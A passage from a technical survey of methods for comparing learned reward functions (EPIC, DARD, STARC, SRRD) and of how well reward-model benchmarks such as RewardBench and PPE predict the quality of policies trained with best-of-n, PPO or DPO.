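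The test data should cover a broad range of transitions, but this is hard to achieve. The mixture needs an expert, whom somebody has to train or hire first, and it still misses flaws in places that neither the expert nor random movement reaches. Gleave and colleagues point out that every black-box test, including a rollout, is informative only about the transitions it visits. Retraining has one advantage here, because optimising a policy for high reward can lead it to places where the learned reward is too high without anyone suggesting where to look.

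### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

To compute the canonical form, EPIC needs the reward for going from s to every other state, including states the agent can't reach in one step. For a home robot, this would mean scoring a jump across the room. A neural network that wasn't trained on such jumps gives them arbitrary scores, which affect the canonical form of every transition.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the independent draws with predictions from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

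$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where S' is now a state that can follow s, and S'' one that can follow s'. Shaping still cancels, and the Pearson distance is computed as before. Only the last term can still involve impossible transitions, because S'' need not be reachable from S', but the two states are at least close together.

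In their Bouncing Balls environment, an agent crosses a space to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. Distances are again in thousandths, with data from random actions:

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Shaped true reward, random noise on impossible transitions | 642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Fitted to labels from the shaped reward | 690 | 28 | 12.0 |
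| Fitted in the same way, but on randomly paired states | 14 | 12 | 11.9 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 697 | 110 | 10.8 |

Under EPIC, the fitted reward is almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated one would be, yet it trained a better policy than the true reward did. The shaping in its labels probably made it easier to learn from. The fourth row supports the explanation that the distance was large because the network had not trained on the impossible jumps EPIC uses. After it trained on them, its EPIC distance fell from 690 to 14.

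Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks the squared distance between the two states as an input, which makes jumps troublesome, so the size of the effect isn't typical. In a second environment, a simulated robot arm called Reacher, the networks had ordinary inputs and the fitted reward's EPIC distance was only 182. EPIC still wrongly placed a preference-based reward closer to the truth, at 165, although policies trained on that reward earned a return of 33, compared with 82 for the fitted reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 49.7 for the fitted reward and 63.5 for the preference-based one, but that gap is too small to suggest such a large difference in return.

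DARD needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and it assumes that this won't change much in deployment. If a new environment allows transitions that were previously impossible, reward errors that DARD ignored start to matter. DARD also does poorly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, because subtracting the neighbours' rewards leaves little except noise. This can happen when a robot moves in tiny time steps and is rewarded based on its distance to a goal. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze.

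Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove a regret bound for DARD either. Skalse and colleagues, who introduced STARC, show that impossible transitions can still distort DARD distances. In their example, three states follow one another in a circle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones. Every policy earns zero under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

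### STARC: averaging over chance

EPIC and DARD still treat two reward functions as different when they differ only in how they spread reward across an action's possible next states, even though each action's average reward is the same. STARC ("standardised reward comparison") is a family of distances that ignore this difference too, and all of them are computed in the same three steps.

To *canonicalise* a reward, STARC maps all versions that differ by shaping or redistribution to a single representative. One formula that does this is

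$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where the average is over the next states that the action can really lead to, and V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy π, such as acting at random. The result is the advantage of taking action a once over simply following π. To *normalise*, STARC divides the canonical reward by its size, so that scale no longer matters. To *compare*, it measures how far apart the two normalised rewards are, for example with the L₂ distance, which then runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

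In the two-state world, random actions earn 0.5 per step, so both states have a value of 5 under the plain reward. Entering state 1 then has a canonical reward of 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5. Under the shaped reward, state 0 has a value of 5 and state 1 has a value of 0, so the canonical reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 is still 5.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues also describe this geometrically. They represent each policy as a list of how often it makes each transition, with later steps discounted. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and summing gives the policy's expected return, so a reward function is a vector in the space of such lists, and policies further in its direction have higher returns. Canonicalising removes the component along which no two policies differ, and normalising removes differences in length. Two rewards then differ only by the angle between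 them, and a small angle means that they rank most policies the same way.

STARC distances have two proven properties. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

The left side is the true return lost by using R₂ to choose π₂, and the bracket is the largest possible loss. Soundness therefore means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, as a share of the largest possible, for any pair of policies, including those of an optimiser that stops early. A distance is *complete* if there is also a constant L > 0 such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L times the same bracket times d. A large distance then guarantees that some choice between policies would cause a large loss, again as a share of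 the largest possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so any other distance with both must agree with STARC to that extent.

A complete distance has the drawback of being tied to one environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same reward and regret is always zero. A distance that ignores the environment cannot account for this.

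EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound, because the bound grows with the size of the rewards, ‖R_A‖₂, which can be far larger than anything the agent can influence. For example, a machine might add or subtract 1,000 points on a coin flip at every turn, while the player presses one of two buttons that have no effect on the coin. The true reward gives 1 extra point for the left button and the learned reward gives 1 extra point for the right, so optimizing the learned reward produces the worst possible policy. But nearly all the variation in both rewards comes from the coin, so the EPIC distance is only 0.0005. With γ at 0.9, the EPIC bound permits a regret of about 160, which is true but useless because the choice of button is worth only 10 points in total. STARC averages out the coin flips and places the two rewards at the maximum distance from each other.

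If only one of two otherwise identical rewards includes the coin, EPIC errs in the other direction. The rewards rank all policies in the same order, but EPIC places them about 0.71 apart, as it would unrelated rewards.

### How well do the distances track regret?

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 variants of these measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They computed the regret of each pair's optimal policies and correlated it with each measure. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance, so EPIC and DARD each explained about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC about 73%. Replacing the L₂ norm with the L₁ norm, which adds up absolute values, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Bad choices had much larger effects than good ones, and one combination of norms reduced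 the correlation of EPIC's canonical form with regret to 0.052.

These environments were highly stochastic and most transitions were impossible, which is where averaging over real next states should help most. The rewards were also randomly generated, whereas a trained network's errors are concentrated where it has little data. The result supports the theory, but it doesn't show how large STARC's advantage would be with learned rewards.

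Estimating STARC from samples is harder. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others:

| Compared with the true reward | Exact or expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0 | 0.90 |
| Version with a second, less valuable target | small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the estimated distance to an equivalent reward, which should be zero, is nearly half the largest possible distance, that of an exact opposite. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. Noise probably also explains why the estimate for the opposite reward is too low, because it makes any two rewards look more like unrelated ones. A researcher could use such estimates to rank several candidate rewards but not to certify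 that one of them is safe.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that STARC needs V^π, the value function of a fixed policy. Computing it requires an iterative procedure that can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. The objection is strong in large environments, but evaluating a fixed policy doesn't require searching for a better one, so it can't fail in the way an optimiser does.

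They are concerned with logged data, which includes rewards only for recorded transitions. In a 10-by-10 grid there are 10,000 pairs of a state and a next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of those moves. The usual way of estimating EPIC divides by the number of transitions that complete data would contain, so missing ones distort the averages. In a simulation with eight states, the canonical value of one transition should have been the same however the reward was shaped, and with complete data it was. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, although the unshaped reward was 1.

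Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages to the canonical form, chosen so that shaping cancels using transitions that are likely to be in the data. They prove an upper bound on the remaining shaping that is a third of EPIC's bound and half of DARD's, assuming that data are missing only for state pairs that don't follow from the dynamics. In a grid where the agent could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC was hardly better than comparing the raw rewards, while SRRD recognised equivalent rewards much more reliably.

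They also used each distance to identify which agent a reward had come from, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The improvement was often a few percentage points, and the largest gains came where the researchers had added shaping themselves. Recognising an agent is a different problem from predicting regret. A neural reward model returns a score for any input, so it has no missing values, but its scores on impossible transitions are unreliable, which is the problem DARD addresses.

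### What researchers have used them for

STARC distances have an explicit formula, so theorists can use them in proofs. In a 2024 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate used them to study how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the learner's model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong. STARC distances range from 0 to 1. Any error in the learner's assumptions about the discount factor or how the environment works, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards.

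To see where the discount result comes from, suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. Adding 0.91Φ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward doesn't change the behavior it predicts at a discount of 0.91, so the learner can't rule this addition out. At the real discount of 0.90, it leaves an extra 0.01Φ(s'). If the potential Φ is 1,000 at one state, each visit to that state earns an extra 10 points, enough to outweigh a true reward of 1 point per step. Misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is doesn't cause this problem. These results are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards, or using a less demanding distance than STARC, might allow better guarantees.

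Experimenters mostly use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to measure the distance between the true reward and rewards from vision-language models, which process images and text. The distance fell in every environment after fine-tuning. The paper takes this as evidence that the better policies came from a better reward, not merely from helpful shaping. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) made EPIC the score of a benchmark for predicting rewards. The benchmark's rewards depend only on the state. The canonical form of such a reward is the reward of the next state, centred and rescaled, so EPIC reduces to a plain correlation.

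*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports less encouraging results for four methods that revise a reward over several rounds. Further rounds didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, and EPIC distance from that reward didn't predict benchmark score. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on a set of robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 on simulated locomotion and control, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

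This need not contradict the PointMaze experiment. The transitions came only from competent policies, the narrow kind of coverage that hid the mirage. A reward can also differ greatly from the reference and still have the same best behaviour, and the regret bound gives no reason to expect a reward at distance 0.5 to do better than one at 0.6. EPIC may be able to distinguish an excellent copy of the true reward from a bad one but not to rank rewards that are all fairly far from it.

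### When there is no true reward to compare with

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards. Most applications have none, but two learned rewards can still be compared with each other. If they are 0.6 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward. A large distance therefore proves that at least one reward is wrong, but not which one. Rewards trained on similar data can share their mistakes, so a small distance is only weak evidence that both are accurate.

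Gleave and colleagues suggest examining one reward closely and using the regret bound to extend the findings to rewards near it, but the bound is so loose that those rewards would have to be almost identical. Nyanhongo and colleagues make a more modest proposal, which is to measure how far a reward has moved since its last update during inverse reinforcement learning. Some methods train a policy after each update to check the new reward, and this measurement could show when the reward has settled and avoid some of that training.

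People's preferences are another possible reference. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's ranking of runs with the ranking by return:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ counts pairs that only the person ties. The coefficient σ runs from −1 to 1. The items compared can be runs or gambles between runs. In one of the paper's examples, a reward gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4 points, more than staying parked. These four items form six pairs. Someone who would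 rather stay parked than take the gamble orders five of the six pairs as the reward does, so σ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if all the runs start from the same distribution of states. The same condition applies to correlations between returns. In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient than when they could only read the reward functions. This result comes from a small test world and is not a comparison with EPIC or retraining.

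*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a known true reward, because training policies in its environments would have taken too much compute. The paper argues that the coefficient checks how a reward ranks all runs, not only the best ones. But counting every pair equally also makes the coefficient a weaker predictor of regret. The reward model in the earlier thousand-output example would have a coefficient of 0.996, even though it scored the worst output highest.

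### One prompt, one answer

The distances are much simpler for a language model that gives one answer and stops. There are no later states, so impossible transitions are no longer a concern, and shaping only adds a separate constant to the scores for each prompt. Canonicalising subtracts from each score the average score of answers to the same prompt, and normalising divides all the results by their overall standard deviation. The Pearson distance between two reward models then follows from the ordinary correlation between their resulting scores.

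Subtracting each prompt's average score before comparing two reward functions can change the result. Suppose the true reward gives two answers to a tax question scores of 2 and 1, and two poems scores of 1 and 2. A reward model gives the tax answers 52 and 51 and the poems 1 and 2. The raw scores have a correlation of 0.02 with the true ones, which is a distance of 0.70. After subtracting each prompt's average, the two sets of scores are identical. Any rescaling should use the same factor for every prompt, because stretching the scores more on some prompts than on others changes how a policy trades off reward on one prompt against reward on another.

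Some language-model research already takes these steps, though it doesn't call the result a distance. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models by the difference between each model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of that model's scores. The subtraction removes any constant added to every score for that prompt, and the division removes the scale.

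None of this solves the coverage problem. In the thousand-output example, the reward model's scores correlate at 0.987 with the true rewards, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.08. The preference-based reward in PointMaze was about as far from its true reward, and policies trained on it were good, but fully optimising this reward model always yields the worst output. Soundness allows this because the constant U may depend on the environment, and here U has to grow with the number of possible outputs. With a million outputs, the same single error gives a distance of only 0.0026, but the regret after full optimisation is still the largest possible.

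## How well does ranking accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

Most developers compare candidate reward models by their ranking accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, rather than measuring the distance between reward functions or training a policy on every candidate. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Measuring it takes little compute. A reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes to complete RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark. High accuracy does not guarantee a good policy, as the thousand-output example shows, where an accuracy of 99.8% went with the worst possible policy. Accuracy could still be a useful guide if, among the reward models people build, the more accurate ones tend to produce better policies. Researchers have tested this several times since 2024 and reported correlations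 ranging from below zero to 0.87.

### How the benchmarks are built and scored

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024, and later benchmarks followed its format. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering ordinary chat, chat with deliberately tricky pairs, safety and reasoning. The worse answer may be a buggy program or an unnecessary refusal. Guessing which answer is better scores 50%. Most of the prompts and answers came from existing evaluations of language models.

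*RewardBench 2* (2025), from an overlapping team, is a harder version of the test, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions people had typed to chatbots that no earlier benchmark had used. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it ranks the good one first, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time would pass 73% of these items if its mistakes were independent.

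The prompts fall into six domains. Five cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties questions count as much as the 495 on staying on topic. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on exact instructions.

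*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark meant to predict the quality of the trained model. One of its two parts consists of 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes came from 6,120 people and cover 20 models. The best reward model tested matched about 67% of the votes, excluding ties.

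The other part of PPE has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt. All 32 come from the same language model, so a reward model has to tell correct answers from similar incorrect ones, as it must during training, and can't succeed by favouring a better model's responses. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

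Frick and colleagues also used the 32 responses to measure more than pairwise accuracy. For each number K from 1 to 32, they drew K responses, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and recorded how often it was correct. Plotting this against K gives a small test of overoptimisation. On programming problems, the selected response was correct less often as K grew for many reward models. One of them, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored the correct program higher in only 44% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

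### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the link between accuracy and policy quality in a controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy.

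For every reward model, they optimised the same starting policy by best-of-n and by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, with no KL penalty. To score the result they used the *normalised drop ratio*:

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

J is the expected gold reward, π̂ is the policy optimised on the proxy, and π_gold is a policy optimised on the gold model with the same settings. If the starting policy earns 1 point, the gold-trained policy 3 and the proxy-trained policy 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. Wen and colleagues call the ratio a measure of regret, although higher values are better. A value of 1 means that the proxy-trained policy gained as much gold reward as the gold-trained one, 0 means that it gained none, and a negative value means that it lost some. Dividing by the gold-trained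 policy's gain makes results comparable across gold models with different scales.

Accuracy here means how often the proxy agreed with the gold model about RewardBench's pairs of answers. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Wen and colleagues also recorded where the policy from the most accurate proxy ranked among all the policies, and averaged one divided by that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for picking one of the nine proxies at random. Picking the most accurate proxy was therefore better than picking at random, but it often didn't give the best policy, and proxies with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

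A calculation shows how far this departs from the simplest theory, regressional Goodhart with normally distributed scores and noise. For that case, Wen and colleagues derive the link between accuracy and the share of each extra point of proxy score that is real. They solve it numerically, but their integral simplifies to

$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

where a is the accuracy and s the share. At 75% accuracy half of every extra point is real, at 85% about 0.79, and at 90% about 0.90. If noise of this kind were the whole story, two reward models with equal accuracy would be equally safe to optimise. The measured points included outliers far from this curve. With the reward model trained on clean labels as gold, the gold score hardly fell under heavy best-of-n optimisation. With one trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

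The correlations in this experiment are probably higher than a developer would see, because the ten reward models differ only in how many of their training labels were wrong. The reward models a developer chooses between also differ in their underlying language model, their training data and their labellers' preferences.

### Which comparisons make the best test

Wen and colleagues used the same set-up to test whether changing the test data made accuracy a better predictor. Matching the prompts to the policy's task helped with best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the policy's results on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs. Matching did not help under PPO, where the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15. They suggest that prompts of different kinds affect one another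 in PPO, because a single policy learns from all of them.

As GPT-4o reworded a larger share of the test prompts, or replaced them with new prompts of the same type, the correlation between ranking accuracy and PPO results fell steadily. The correlation with best-of-n results was less sensitive to rewording.

The experiment gave little support for drawing test answers from the model that is about to be optimised. Those answers gave correlations of 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture of answers from many models. The quality of the answers being compared mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n set a middling answer against a poor one, while those for PPO set an excellent answer against a middling one. PPO pushes the policy further, so it depends more on the reward model's ability to distinguish between high-quality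 answers. A benchmark that pairs good answers with obvious failures therefore tests the wrong part of the quality range for PPO.

Labelling more answers per prompt also helped slightly. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, with uncertainties of up to 0.05. For a fixed total number of answers, using more answers per prompt was generally better than using more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of comparisons and simulated labellers whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the benefit shrank quickly for best-of-n and was insignificant for PPO.

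### What Chatbot Arena's voters preferred

Wen and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges, whereas Frick and colleagues used people. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly from pairs of better and worse answers. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 answers. The answer the reward model scored highest became the better one, and another, drawn at random by rank, became the worse. Everything else was the same for all nine reward models.

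The trained models were then tested on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models, and received 12,190 votes. The unmodified starting model scored 1178. The best of the nine trained models scored 1216 and the worst 1172, each give or take about 10 points. On the usual Elo scale, the best would beat the worst in 56% of votes. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, produced no detectable improvement. The two highest-scoring models were trained with the Athene reward models, which several of PPE's authors had helped to build.

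Accuracy on the human comparisons predicted these scores best. A reward model can also rank the 20 language models in PPE by how often it prefers their answers, but agreement between that ranking and the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that such totals are too coarse. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while misjudging many individual answers, and training uses the individual judgements. Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics was the best single predictor. Accuracy on the human comparisons did better than any measure of correctness, though its lead shrank slightly when Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style.

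They also compared ways of combining the scores from different kinds of prompt, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics. A score near the bottom of each reward model's range predicted the votes better than its average did, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. Their explanation is that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. For example, two reward models could both average 70% accuracy, one scoring 70% on each of three kinds of prompt and the other 85%, 85% and 40%. The second is wrong more often than right on the third kind of prompt, so it teaches the policy to give worse answers there, and its extra accuracy elsewhere may not make up for that.

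Nine reward models are few for drawing these conclusions, since a correlation of 0.80 among nine models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also looked at many combinations of metric, prompt category and quantile, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to be higher than its true value.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. All nine reward models had scored well on it, so the experiment tested whether RewardBench could order models already near its top. Tuning to the benchmark may also have contributed. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the old one.

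### One set of reward models, opposite correlations

*RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87, which seems to contradict this. The figure comes from best-of-16 with 113 reward models. A language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each reward model was scored on the answers it picked. The researchers chose this fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice among them made little difference.

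They also trained policies by PPO against 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model, which averages 54.1 on a set of nine tests. The reward models fall into three groups:

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that share the policy's ancestry and training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three made deliberately bad with flipped labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
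| Five with a different ancestry or different prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Within the first group, a 19-point difference in benchmark score corresponded to a difference of about one point in the policy's performance, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. In the last group, the benchmark put the five reward models in the same order as their best-of-16 results and in the reverse order of their PPO results. PPO training with the highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, barely improved the policy.

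The paper does not give correlations for PPO, but the scores it lists are enough to calculate them:

| Benchmark and use | All 17 reward models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench, best-of-16 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench, PPO | 0.81 | −0.81 |

Leaving out three reward models that nobody would use reverses the sign of the correlation for PPO on both benchmarks. The choice of which reward models to include can explain most of the dispute between the two papers. Accuracy predicts a great deal when some of the reward models are broken, but much less when all of them are reasonably good, and some other difference between them can then easily outweigh it. Here that difference was the mismatch in the last group. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation for PPO is about −0.25, but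 the policies differ too slightly for that to mean much. PPE's human-preference score has the same problem. Its correlation with the PPO results is −0.29 among the same 14 reward models.

The PPO scores may also make the reward models look more alike than they are. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from training across several settings. A reward model whose policy kept improving could therefore have received the same score as one whose policy peaked early and then collapsed.

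### Evidence from 2026

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge what suits a particular person. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a real user, with a list of points that the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addresses those points and another that avoids them, and human raters found both good in general. Without information about the user, the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash itself. With the user's list, it reached 98% to 99%.

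To test whether the benchmark predicts results, Ma and colleagues optimised a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against six reward models, and a larger Qwen model judged its answers against the users' lists. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks for personal preferences did worse, at 0.14 or below. Correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, because with six reward models a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

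A single reward model accounts for most of the gap:

| Reward model | Rank by accuracy | Rank after best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest accuracy, at 54%, more than 11 points below the next lowest, yet it came second on both measures of outcome. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust because each accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs. That makes the six accuracies precise, but it doesn't show how a seventh reward model would behave. The PPO runs, which had no KL penalty, were also erratic. Two of the six policies ended up worse on average than the untrained model. Another scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions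 but 0.02 on questions about society, while the untrained model scored about 0.14 on each.

*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published p-values imply that only nine reward models were tested, so this difference is far too small to show that the specialised benchmark predicts better. The best-of-n results were scored by how closely the chosen replies resembled those of real counsellors, but a reply can be good without resembling a counsellor's.

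Other work from 2026 also found that accuracy alone is a weak predictor of RLHF results. *R-Align* (2026) found that, for reward models that write out their reasoning, accuracy had a consistently low correlation with those results, while a score that also checks the reasoning had a much higher one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that weighting each mistake by the harm it does to training usually improves the correlation too, though it can still be weak.

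### Why the studies disagree

The main results differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Judge of the policy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n; PPO | Another of the ten | 0.75; 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Arena voters | Up to 0.80 for PPE; negative for RewardBench |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard tests | 0.87 |
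| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16; PPO | Language model with users' lists | 0.26; 0.37 |

The optimiser determines which of the reward model's mistakes affect the result. Best-of-16 picks one of 16 answers, which is close to what the benchmarks test, while PPO can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the benchmarks. As Frick and colleagues used it, DPO is closer to best-of-n, because the reward model labelled a fixed batch of the starting model's answers and did not score anything the policy wrote later. They warn that PPO may involve more overoptimisation and require different qualities in a reward model.

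Ranking accuracy predicts results inconsistently even with best-of-n. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier comparison in which RewardBench's Spearman correlation with best-of-n results lay between −0.4 and 0.4. They also compared six reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One with only a moderate score for finding mistakes came first in four of six practical uses. The models' order also changed with the policy that wrote the solutions.

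How well a benchmark predicts policy quality depends on how the policy is judged. The gold model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the same architecture and mostly the same labels as the proxies, so errors common to all ten could not count against any of them. Judging policies by Arena votes favours a benchmark made of Arena votes, because voters respond to style as well as content. Standard tests of mathematics and coding favour a benchmark that rewards correct answers. A reward model trained for tact might do badly on all of these and still be the right choice for its purpose. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that many reward models encode one organisation's rules about what to refuse or avoid, so a general benchmark may not be a fair test of them.

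Using the same prompts for the benchmark and the policy seems to help, but it isn't decisive. Wen and colleagues used RewardBench's prompts for both, and the benchmark predicted policy quality less well when they rewrote them. Ma and colleagues also used the same prompts for both, and judged the policies by the lists that defined the benchmark's labels, yet found the weakest correlations. *RewardBench 2* kept its prompts separate from the standard tests and found the strongest correlation, probably more because its 113 reward models were varied than because of the prompts. With that many models, the correlation of 0.87 is fairly precise, with a confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.91, though many of the models were trained from the same handful of base models.

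All these studies use accuracy, which measures only whether the better response gets the higher score. Gehrmann suspects that benchmark scores and policy quality diverge partly because accuracy ignores *calibration*, or whether the size of the gap between two scores matches the difference in quality. Two reward models can rank every pair identically yet differ in scale, which affects how far the policy moves under a KL penalty. The Ties questions in RewardBench 2 are a partial exception, because their scoring compares gaps with one another. Liu and colleagues note that the spread of a reward model's scores can also affect how well a policy learns from it.

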